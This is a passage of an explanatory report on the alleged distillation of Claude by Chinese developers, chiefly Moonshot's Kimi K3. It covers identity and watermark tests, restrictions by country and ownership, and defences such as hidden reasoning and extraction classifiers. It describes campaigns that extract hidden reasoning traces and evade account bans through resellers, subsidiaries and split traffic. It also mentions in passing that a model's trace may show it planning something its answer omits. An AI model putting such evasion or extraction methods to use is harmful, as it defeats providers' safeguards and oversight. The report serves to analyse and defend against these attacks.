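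or less than two hours on a thousand chips. Even all 23 million exchanges would take only about two days. Real chips would probably run K3 less efficiently than this, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

The order of the training stages is a tighter limit. Moonshot could have used June's examples for fine-tuning and still had 34 days to train the nine versions with RL and merge them. July's examples would have left two weeks for all of these stages and the tests it published at launch. Moonshot could still have added July's examples in a short final round, or used Fable 5 to write RL tasks and grade answers. Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3 late in its development, but could not have been its foundation. Older Claude models are more plausible sources for the earlier stages, because Moonshot's alleged campaign began a year before K3 came out.

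Moonshot had some access to Fable 5 before the launch, directly or through someone else. According to its benchmark notes, Moonshot ran Fable 5 on several tests "in our evaluation", and a third party ran it on the kernel tasks. Some of Moonshot's Fable traffic may therefore have been benchmarking, which isn't distillation, though it might still break Anthropic's regional restrictions.

### When a model calls itself Claude

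Soon after the launch, users shared a screenshot in which K3 identified itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a LessWrong post from the MATS research programme, describes a small test of this. On 17 July the researchers asked K3 who it was, with no prior instructions, and it answered "Claude" in four of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. When they tried again on 20 July, K3 never answered "Claude" in 40 runs. They suspect Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

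Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran a similar test with controls. According to the MATS post, a Qwen model and a GPT model never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one wording of the question. The controls show that these two models rarely or never make the mistake, but not how many models would make it without having been distilled from Claude. Treating the test as proof would require knowing that false-positive rate.

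Some models claim to be another model even though they probably weren't distilled from it. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reportedly claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and hardly anyone would conclude that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* offers an innocent explanation, which is that the web is full of text written by and about AI assistants, so a model can learn in pretraining that an assistant is probably called ChatGPT or Claude. In Chinese text, "DeepSeek" is a likelier name. Checking what a model calls itself can also miss real distillation, because a distiller can easily replace "Claude" with its own model's name in the training data.

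If Moonshot forwarded K3 users' requests to Claude in the way Anthropic alleges, Claude may also have written some of the answers that said "Claude". Repeating the test on downloaded weights would rule this out.

Greenblatt's most interesting result, which is harder to explain away, came from prefilling, in which he wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 then produced labels such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which software uses to request a particular version of Claude. The real Claude models don't describe themselves this way, so K3 probably didn't learn the labels from ordinary conversations with Claude. Records of API calls pair the labels with Claude's answers, and a distiller would have many such records. But public code and documentation also contain the labels, so the evidence isn't conclusive. It also points to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rather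 than Fable 5, and the US agencies' list for Moonshot doesn't include Opus 4.5.

### Style and uneven skills

If K3 had learned from a lot of Claude's text, it might also write like Claude. The MATS researchers compared seven models, each with and without an instruction such as "You are Claude". Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of responses. K3 did so in 11%, whether or not it had been told it was Claude, and GPT-5.2 never did. K3 used dashes about as often as GPT-5.2, while Sonnet 4.6 didn't use them at all in these answers. Greenblatt found that K3 expressed its values in Claude-like phrases, but its reasoning traces were closer in style to OpenAI's models.

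Like Claude, K3 also almost never lied when the researchers offered it a reward for lying. But GPT-5.2 almost never did either, so this may just reflect how developers now train assistants. The researchers call their analysis of style exploratory and say their identity results do not prove distillation. They chose the phrases by hand. They also compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, so the results provide very little evidence about Fable 5. A developer that wanted only Claude's coding skill could also have filtered out or rewritten Claude's style.

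Another way to look for distillation is to check for gaps in a model's skills. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that K3 was far behind the leading models in an independent British test of cybersecurity and was also weak in maths, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. This is plausible for cybersecurity, because Claude's safeguards would block many of the requests a distiller would need to make. But a developer that spent little of its own training on hacking would get the same result. The suggestion about maths fits poorly with the US agencies' account, in which maths is one of the skills Moonshot distilled.

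### What stronger proof would look like

A teacher's developer can plant a signal in the answers it gives to suspicious accounts. For example, it can secretly choose between two equally good phrasings according to a rule and check later whether another model follows the same rule. If an unrelated model would match the rule half the time, it should score about 500 in 1,000 independent trials, with a standard deviation of about 16. A suspected student that scored 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, a result that chance would produce less than once in a billion tests. The student would be unlikely to have learned the rule from the public web, because only the suspicious accounts received the marked answers. Rewriting the answers before training could remove the signal, though, so failing to find it would not clear the student's developer.

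Anthropic could also use its logs without having planted anything. It could compare the probabilities K3 assigns to answers sent to accounts Anthropic attributes to Moonshot with those it assigns to similar answers sent to unrelated customers. If K3 consistently assigned higher probabilities to the first group, exposure to Claude's text on the web would be a poor explanation, since that should affect both groups equally. The difference might be too small to detect if Moonshot used each answer only once, or if later RL had changed the model a great deal. The test is possible because K3's weights are open, so anyone who runs the model can read all its token probabilities.

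Shared mistakes are weaker evidence, but finding them doesn't require private logs. If two models give the same wrong answers more often than their general ability would predict, one may have learned them from the other, or both may have learned them from the same web pages. To measure how often such tests are wrong, researchers would need many models whose training data they know, but commercial developers rarely disclose theirs.

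### What open release changes

If a court or regulator established that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, Moonshot could stop offering K3 through its own service, but it could not recall the weights. By August another account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed copies of the files from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The 96 files total about 1.6 terabytes. Sanctions could hurt Moonshot and make later models harder to build, but they would not make K3 less capable.

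Anyone can also use K3 as a teacher model, so any skill that Moonshot took from Claude could spread to developers who have never sent Anthropic a request and who may not be breaching K3's licence.

Running K3 still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 AI chips. Within days of the launch, Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

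## Blocking access by country and ownership

Evidence that one model was distilled from another usually emerges after the student model is finished, when its weights may already be public. Developers can act earlier by refusing service, which keeps a company from querying their model and collecting its answers. American developers have mostly done so voluntarily, through their own terms of service. They first checked customers' locations, then their identities, and Anthropic went on to check their ownership.

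### From a country list to an ownership rule

In mid-2024 OpenAI did not offer its products in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Chinese government also blocked ChatGPT. Developers there still used OpenAI's models. They got access through the API, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* describes them using proxies to reach it.

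OpenAI announced that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among them. No government had ordered the block, and OpenAI gave no specific reason for it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an identity check that required organisations to provide a government ID from a supported country to use its most advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, analysts at the research firm Forrester thought OpenAI wanted to keep out malicious developers and tie each developer to a single client organisation.

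Neither step affected a Chinese company's subsidiary in a supported country such as Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. The ban includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such jurisdictions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own models through distillation.

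Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, called Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms the first formal, public one of its kind by a major American AI company, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*.

### The present rules

A Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese technology company can buy Google's models and may be able to buy OpenAI's, but Anthropic's terms exclude it.

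OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may suspend anyone who uses its services, or offers access to them, in a place not on the list. It also blocks customers who use payment methods from outside the list, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. OpenAI has no general ban based on ownership. It explained to the Financial Times in July 2026 that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*.

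OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military, but the sales were legal. Google said it offers its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups on the Pentagon's blacklist*. Google also said that geographical restrictions alone can't stop sophisticated actors.

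Anthropic restricts access by both location and ownership. Its *Commercial Terms* also require a customer's own users to comply with the regional policy, so a business can't legitimately buy access to Claude and pass it on to people in China.

### What each check can establish

| What the provider checks | What it can miss | Whom it can wrongly refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | Requests relayed through a supported country | Travellers |
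| Payment method | Someone abroad who pays for the real user | People living abroad who still use a bank at home |
| Legal identity | A real person or company acting for someone else | Customers whose valid documents fail the check |
| Ownership | Resellers, and owners who don't appear in the records | Foreign subsidiaries with no interest in distillation |

Identity checks could make large campaigns much harder. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation. If OpenAI required verification for every account, an operator with 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 people with valid documents. But OpenAI requires it only for certain products and models, and those who fail can keep the access they already have.

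Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similarly partial system. Anthropic may ask for a photo ID and a live selfie when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, while OpenAI accepts only those issued by countries it supports. These can include residence permits, so a Chinese citizen living in France could apparently pass OpenAI's check with a French one.

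Neither company lists ownership records among what customers must normally provide. A registration number helps Anthropic look up a corporate customer, but the registry entry may show only the customer's immediate shareholders, or none.

Indirect ownership is also hard to count. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a Singapore firm, multiplying the two gives the Chinese company a 36% stake, below Anthropic's threshold. But the Chinese company still controls the Singapore firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method for counting, but its broader wording about control suggests it would refuse this customer. Anthropic would probably accept a firm in which Chinese investors hold 40% and have no control.

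### Resellers, clouds and traded conversations

All these checks apply to the account holder, who may not be the person asking the questions. The US agencies use the term "transfer stations" for grey-market intermediaries that resell access to American models. A transfer station relays customers' requests through accounts it holds in places where the developer sells its service, then returns the answers. The developer sees the intermediary's location, payment details and identity rather than the customer's.

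Such businesses can survive many bans. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one the company closes. The networks also spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single company sees all of it.

Cloud platforms are a legitimate route to the same models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to Claude through Azure, so the buyer is a customer of both companies. Anthropic can write its restrictions into the terms, as Anthropic (2024) did for Claude on Google's cloud, but it may depend on the cloud company to identify the buyer. The 2025 ownership rule also covers customers who buy through cloud platforms, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

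Aggregators offer many developers' models through one interface, which helps ordinary programmers compare or switch models. But according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they also automatically obscure information about the user.

Even an intermediary that wants to comply may not know where its traffic comes from. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received one of OpenAI's warnings in 2024 and tried to block the offending users. His projects used different API keys, the codes that identify software to OpenAI, and he couldn't tell which of them those users' requests came through.

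An intermediary can also keep a copy of every question and answer it relays. These logs are valuable training data because they contain ordinary users' real tasks, including long coding sessions, together with a leading model's responses. A developer that bought them could distil the model without having an account that the provider could ban. However, the developer would risk getting lower-quality data, since it might be unable to confirm which model wrote the answers.

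The logs can expose users' private documents or passwords to people they have never dealt with. DeepSeek's customers faced the same risk if, as alleged, the company forwarded their requests to Claude.

### Evidence that access continued

Chinese researchers kept using OpenAI's models after the 2024 block. As described earlier, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University team distilled o1, which OpenAI launched two months after the block began. The researchers may have obtained o1's answers through someone in a supported country.

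Chinese companies also got around the ownership rule. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that the financial technology company Ant had given staff Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies had used foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law. They weren't necessarily distillation, since the engineers may only have wanted help with their code.

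Anthropic's counts are the largest body of evidence. Almost all the dated exchanges in its 2026 disclosures took place after the ownership rule came into force, and the September total of about 190 million was far above the 16 million in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the figures don't show how much larger the campaigns would have been without restrictions.

A block also has to stop nearly all exchanges to prevent distillation for fine-tuning. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba between May and July, 1.5 million would have remained, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its six small models. Blocks can be more effective against uses that need a steady supply of answers, such as having Claude grade a student model's attempts throughout a long RL run.

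### Evidence that access became harder

According to the agencies, Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and built software that switches routes when one fails. These precautions take a lot of work, and the companies would have had less reason to take them if their accounts were safe from blocking.

Anthropic also tightened enforcement in the summer of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), reports a wave of bans in late June and early July that closed personal and team accounts without warning. The article is sensational and gives no count, but accounts that can be closed overnight are unreliable for a company's daily work.

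A simple formula shows when bans start to matter. If p is the ordinary price of an exchange, c the cost of setting up an account and n the number of exchanges before a ban, then

$$\text{cost per exchange} \approx p + \frac{c}{n}$$

The accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If replacing a banned account cost $10, an invented figure, bans would add less than one cent to the distiller's cost per exchange. A 1,000-token answer from Claude Fable 5 costs five cents at the list price, so the distiller would hardly notice. If identity checks raised the cost of an account to $100, bans would add almost nine cents per exchange. Catching $10 accounts after a tenth as many exchanges would add the same amount. Doing both would add about 87 cents, so identity checks and fast detection are much more useful together than either is alone.

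Distillers can also pay less by sharing premium subscriptions instead of paying for each token. The agencies therefore advise developers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. No public figures compare what a Chinese developer paid for an American model's answers before and after the blocks, so it isn't clear that access became more expensive overall.

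### The least protected provider

OpenAI has argued that one company can't solve the problem by tightening its own defences, because adversaries will turn to the least protected provider. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its safeguards and used other models, which fits this argument. But the least protected provider may not be a full substitute, since a distiller learns less from it if its model is weaker. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model suggests that distillers care about quality.

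Anthropic's ownership rule is stricter than OpenAI's, which could send Chinese companies to OpenAI. OpenAI defends its policy by saying it serves Chinese-owned companies only where it can enforce safeguards and monitor misuse. This defence has some merit, because a subsidiary that buys under its own name is easier to watch than an unknown customer behind a reseller. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. It told the Financial Times only after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. Outsiders can't tell how much Alibaba had collected before the suspension.

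Sharing information makes it harder for a distiller to avoid detection by splitting requests among providers. Suppose each of three companies investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 100,000 similar requests a day. A distiller that sends 80,000 to each will escape all three, but if they pooled their data they would see 240,000. When one company discovers a distiller, sharing also lets the others act before it has collected much from their models.

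American developers can exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies also want aggregators included, which makes sense because aggregators are among the few who can see a customer's requests to several developers. Even so, indicators go out of date as operators replace their accounts, and operators can still get access through a provider that doesn't take part.

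### Who bears the costs

Location checks affect many people who have nothing to do with distillation. OpenAI warns that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported country and may still see errors after they return. Chinese start-ups that had built products on OpenAI's API lost access in 2024, whether or not they were training models.

Identity checks also fail for some honest customers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization could not be verified*, a user paying $200 describes trying a passport, a driving licence and a national ID without success. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't explain its decisions further. Anthropic offers an appeal form.

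Researchers and students face extra checks because distillers have posed as them. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most often.

Verification also requires people to hand over sensitive documents. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about how long companies might keep their data and what for. Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, that Anthropic can view them when necessary, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. Customers still have to trust both companies with their data.

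An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ownership rule would also cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". That gives competitors a reason not to copy it. In July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier developer that refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world.

Blocks also give Chinese developers customers. When OpenAI announced its 2024 restrictions, Alibaba and Zhipu publicly encouraged OpenAI's users to switch to their models (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Zhang (2024) argued in the state-run China Daily that the block would hurt some start-ups but might push them to innovate. The effect is hard to separate from that of China's own block on ChatGPT, which already protected domestic developers. Cook thought the immediate commercial effect of Anthropic's rule might be modest, partly because many of the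 affected companies were already choosing Chinese models.

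## Hiding reasoning traces and altering outputs

A developer can keep answering a suspicious customer but make its answers less useful as training data, mainly by hiding the model's reasoning trace. It can also change the visible text so that a model trained on it learns less, or add a statistical watermark and later check other models for it. Developers hide the trace from every customer, so a distiller can't get it by using a reseller to conceal its identity.

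### How developers came to hide reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start and showed users a summary written by a second model. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, OpenAI said that hiding the trace let o1 reason without a content filter, so that its own staff could read the unedited text. It also acknowledged that this protected a "competitive advantage". To enforce the policy, OpenAI sent some users emails threatening to cut off their access, and a few thought the word "reasoning" alone had triggered the warning.

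Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with its traces in full view. Google's Gemini also showed its reasoning for a while, and the s1 researchers collected their 1,000 examples from a Gemini model. Google then hid the traces. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Google probably did so because it feared distillation. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic adopted summaries of the traces for its Claude 4 models.

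Anthropic's API now returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block but sends it back with the next request so Claude can use its earlier reasoning.

Hiding traces has a limited effect because open-weight reasoning models still show theirs. A developer that only wants its model to reason at length and check its own work can train it on R1's traces, which DeepSeek permits. Hiding traces protects whatever the closed models do better than the best open ones.

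### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a teacher model responds to a question x with a reasoning trace r and then an answer a. A student that trains on both minimises

$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_t \log q(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \log q(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

If the developer hides the trace, only the answer remains:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_t \log q(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

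Without the reasoning trace, the student model has to get from the question to the answer in one step. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it contains at most ten bits of information and almost none about the method. A 5,000-token trace gives the student 5,000 smaller predictions to learn from. Each depends on the steps before it, and a good base model can already make many of them.

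Answers without reasoning traces are still useful for RL, because software can compare them with the student model's attempts. But the student has to find the method itself. In DeepSeek's comparison, RL probably used more computation than distillation and produced a much weaker model. Hiding traces therefore usefully complements chip controls, because it leaves a distiller with more work that needs chips.

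### What students learn without the full reasoning

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) is one of the few works to measure the difference directly. It studies web agents, models that carry out tasks on websites. The researchers trained students on records of a teacher's sessions with the reasoning left complete, shortened or removed, and measured how often each student succeeded on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites.

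| Reasoning in the training records | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete (about 1,000 characters per block) | 41.5% |
| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

When trained on the teacher's actions without its reasoning, the student completed about a fifth fewer tasks, but it still completed a third of the total. Cutting the reasoning short lowered its success rate more than removing it did, perhaps because the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning.

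In the same experiments, when the researchers gave the teacher a larger budget for thinking, the student's success rate fell to 24.4%, even though the visible traces hadn't become longer. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and condensed it in the trace, but they did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, a summary can be worse training material than no reasoning at all.

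Final answers are also useful for training student models. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) describes training on a mixture of full traces and condensed answers, chosen by question difficulty. Students trained this way learned to spend less effort on easy questions. According to earlier work reviewed in *TraceForge* (2026), reasoning reconstructed from visible output can also teach a student more than answers alone, though with weaker results in coding.

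OpenAI also treats visible output as potentially harmful. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, warns that a student model trained on many benign coding answers may learn skills that also help with cyberattacks. In an internal study of this risk, OpenAI tested how much exact reasoning traces add to a baseline of final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. A distiller can collect everything in that baseline from an ordinary account.

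Hiding reasoning traces also doesn't prevent uses of a model that need only its visible output, such as having Claude grade a student model's answers or write tasks for RL. Lambert considers most distillation rather benign, since developers often use a model to process and refine data they already have, which also needs only visible output.

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Distillers kept trying to extract the hidden reasoning. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the core of one such campaign against its models in July 2026, but doesn't say how much they obtained. In August, researchers reported recovering hidden traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They also reported that the attacks stopped working after the providers strengthened their protections.

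On 12 October Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the reasoning extracted from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards limit where customers can reuse Claude's reasoning, block requests that try to extract it, and make persistent attempts expensive.

Anthropic's API accepts a thinking block only with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule applies to every API account. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic finds the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Any older accounts that distillers already held are therefore exempt on those four models.

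On some models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use the block again. If Anthropic bans an account, its operator can't continue using the saved reasoning from a new account. The rule also protects ordinary customers, since a leaked conversation no longer exposes any private information in the reasoning.

Anthropic screens the requests with two classifiers, models trained to recognise extraction attempts. It had internal and external teams try to get past them, then fixed the weaknesses those teams found, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that his company combines machine learning with human review to spot users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data,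 Semafor reports.

Anthropic also links accounts that use similar wording, payment methods and timing, because thousands of requests may form an abnormal pattern even when each one looks normal. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that usage caps restrict other accounts.

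Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block, even though the customer receives no answer. The reason is clear from the cost of repeated attempts. If each attempt costs p and succeeds with probability s, and attempts are independent, then

$$\text{expected cost per successful extraction} = \frac{p}{s}$$

If each attempt costs five cents and half of them succeed, a distiller pays an average of ten cents per success. If filters reduce the success rate to one in 500, it pays $25. If blocked requests were free, the distiller would pay five cents per success at either rate, because it would be charged only for the attempt that worked.

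### What the companies' figures leave out

Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform, and nobody outside the company has audited the result. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers switched to methods that leave no trace in its logs, the measured total would fall even if the true total did not.

The figure also covers only reasoning, so distillers may be collecting as many ordinary answers and coding sessions as before. They may also have moved to other companies' models. KultureGeek's list of models with the two classifiers (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1) leaves out older and less capable versions of Claude. Anthropic plans to add the classifiers to future models that are powerful enough to attract distillers.

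Even a 99% reduction may leave a lot of text, and a 90% reduction would leave ten times as much. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's exchanges with Claude from May to July contained 151–755 billion tokens. If all of that had been reasoning, a 99% reduction would have left 1.5–7.6 billion tokens, and a 90% reduction would have left 15–76 billion. DeepSeek trained its six small models on 4.3 billion. The defence probably harms a developer that wants a large, continuous supply more than one that needs a few thousand good examples.

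Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system and doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

OpenAI tested whether automated attackers that adapt to the defences they meet could recover reasoning its models had produced earlier. It reports that the attackers succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, but only 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures show how hard the system was to break in a test, while Anthropic's figure describes how much real distillers obtained. The two results support each other a little, but each company chose its own test and evaluated its own results.

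### Changing the text so that a student learns less

Some researchers want to leave the reasoning visible and make it harder to learn from. Antidistillation sampling, a method that Savani and colleagues published in 2025, does this while the teacher is writing. A language model normally picks each token according to its probability p(y). The method gives extra weight to tokens that would harm a student. In simplified form, the new probability is

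$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda d(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\lambda d(y')}}$$

Here d(y) estimates how much training on token y would increase a student's errors on later tasks. The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it estimates this with its own small model, called a proxy student. λ controls how strong the change is, and at zero the teacher behaves normally.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λd is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The weights become 0.6 and about 1.09 (0.4 × 2.718), which normalize to probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher now usually produces the token that was less likely before. One such change may do little harm to the answer, but thousands of them can turn a sound trace into poor training data for a student model.

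Altered outputs also make the teacher less accurate. In Libon and colleagues' summary of the method's results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. A company could hardly sell its best model after such a drop, so it would have to choose a weaker setting or reserve altered outputs for customers it suspects of distillation.

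Rewriting the trace afterwards is meant to avoid that drawback. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes changing the form of the reasoning while keeping its information for human readers. The paper tests this by training Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights on original and rewritten traces and comparing their scores in maths, coding and science.

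Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code showed a feature that silently adds made-up tool definitions to the instructions Claude receives. A developer that trained a model on recorded sessions might teach it about tools that don't exist. The leaked code also showed that Anthropic summarises the reasoning between tool calls.

### Watermarks

A watermark may help show which model a student model learned from, though it doesn't reduce what the student learns. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens before choosing each token, then slightly raises the scores of the favoured ones. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

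Counting favoured tokens works like the test of planted phrasings described for Kimi K3. If a watermark favours half the vocabulary for each token, 400 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 200 favoured ones, give or take 10, so a text with 250 is almost certainly marked.

To detect distillation, the provider would look for the same bias in the student's output. A student trained on enough marked text may pick up a weaker version of the bias, so the provider would need much more than 400 tokens of that output. The provider can easily generate that much if the student is an open-weight model.

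But an ordinary watermark goes into every customer's answers, and many of those end up on the web, where any model could learn the bias. Marking only the answers to suspicious accounts, as in the test for K3, would avoid this problem.

### How the assumed adversary changes the result

Researchers usually test altered-output defences against a distiller that asks each question once and trains on the answers as they arrive. Libon and colleagues argue that this makes the defences look stronger than they are, and that researchers should state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it do.

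They repeated the published test of antidistillation sampling, using one of DeepSeek's distilled 7B models as the teacher, and changed these assumptions one at a time. Modest changes reversed the result. The same defence could reduce a student's accuracy by about 40% or by only a few percent, depending on the distiller. In the original test, students trained on the most heavily altered traces did worse than if they had never seen the traces. When the distiller was slightly more careful, the traces helped the student at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful.

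One argument is that if a provider makes its answers worse for everyone, honest customers who need a correct answer will ask again. It makes little sense to assume that a distiller would be less persistent.

Libon and colleagues tested only one defence, with small models and school maths, so we can't infer from their result how well Anthropic's classifiers or encrypted reasoning work. But it is a reason to distrust any figure reported without a description of the adversary. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by using attackers that adapt, though outsiders can't check how capable those attackers were.

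### Secretly altered responses

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend treating suspected and confirmed distillers differently. When a provider suspects distillation, it can limit the depth of the model's reasoning, vary how the model reaches correct conclusions, or make its style inconsistent. It can also move the user to a less capable model without telling them. Once the provider has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter the responses themselves, also without telling the user.

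Moving a suspected distiller to a weaker model is probably the most effective of these, because a student can't copy skills that its new teacher lacks. Giving wrong answers works less well against a distiller that checks its data. DeepSeek discarded incorrect maths solutions even from its own teacher model, and would presumably do the same with a rival's. In legal work or creative writing, where no program can check the answer, a poor response is more likely to end up in the training set.

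The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs, but they acknowledge that stronger protection makes the model less accurate. The technique also fits the problem badly because it is designed to conceal whether any one person's record is in a data set while preserving the general patterns, which are what a distiller wants.

### What honest users and researchers lose

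Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to check. If the customer sees only a summary, it may omit the step where the model made a mistake, and the customer cannot compare the summary with the original. Simon Willison, a programmer and AI researcher, called o1's hidden reasoning a "big step backwards" for developers who build on these models and want to know how the model evaluated a complex prompt.

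Hiding traces also deprives outside safety researchers of evidence. A trace can show that a model misunderstood a request or was planning something it didn't mention in its answer. OpenAI's staff can read the original traces, but outsiders can read them only for models whose developers publish them, and those models are generally not the most capable. Landymore points out that this concentrates responsibility for aligning the model within OpenAI.

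The limits on reuse mostly create extra work for developers. They may need to rewrite programs that shorten a long conversation or change the available tools halfway through. They can instead tell the API to drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then generate considerably more tokens, which the developers pay for. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to change anything. Anthropic also bears some of the cost of its defences, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

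At a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the classifiers could still block up to 10,000 of every ten million honest requests. We also can't tell from this rate how many of the blocked requests came from distillers. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch 95% of those. Out of a million requests, they would block 950 attempts and, at the full 0.1%, 999 honest requests. More than half of the blocked requests would be honest, and some of the customers who sent them would also have to pay.

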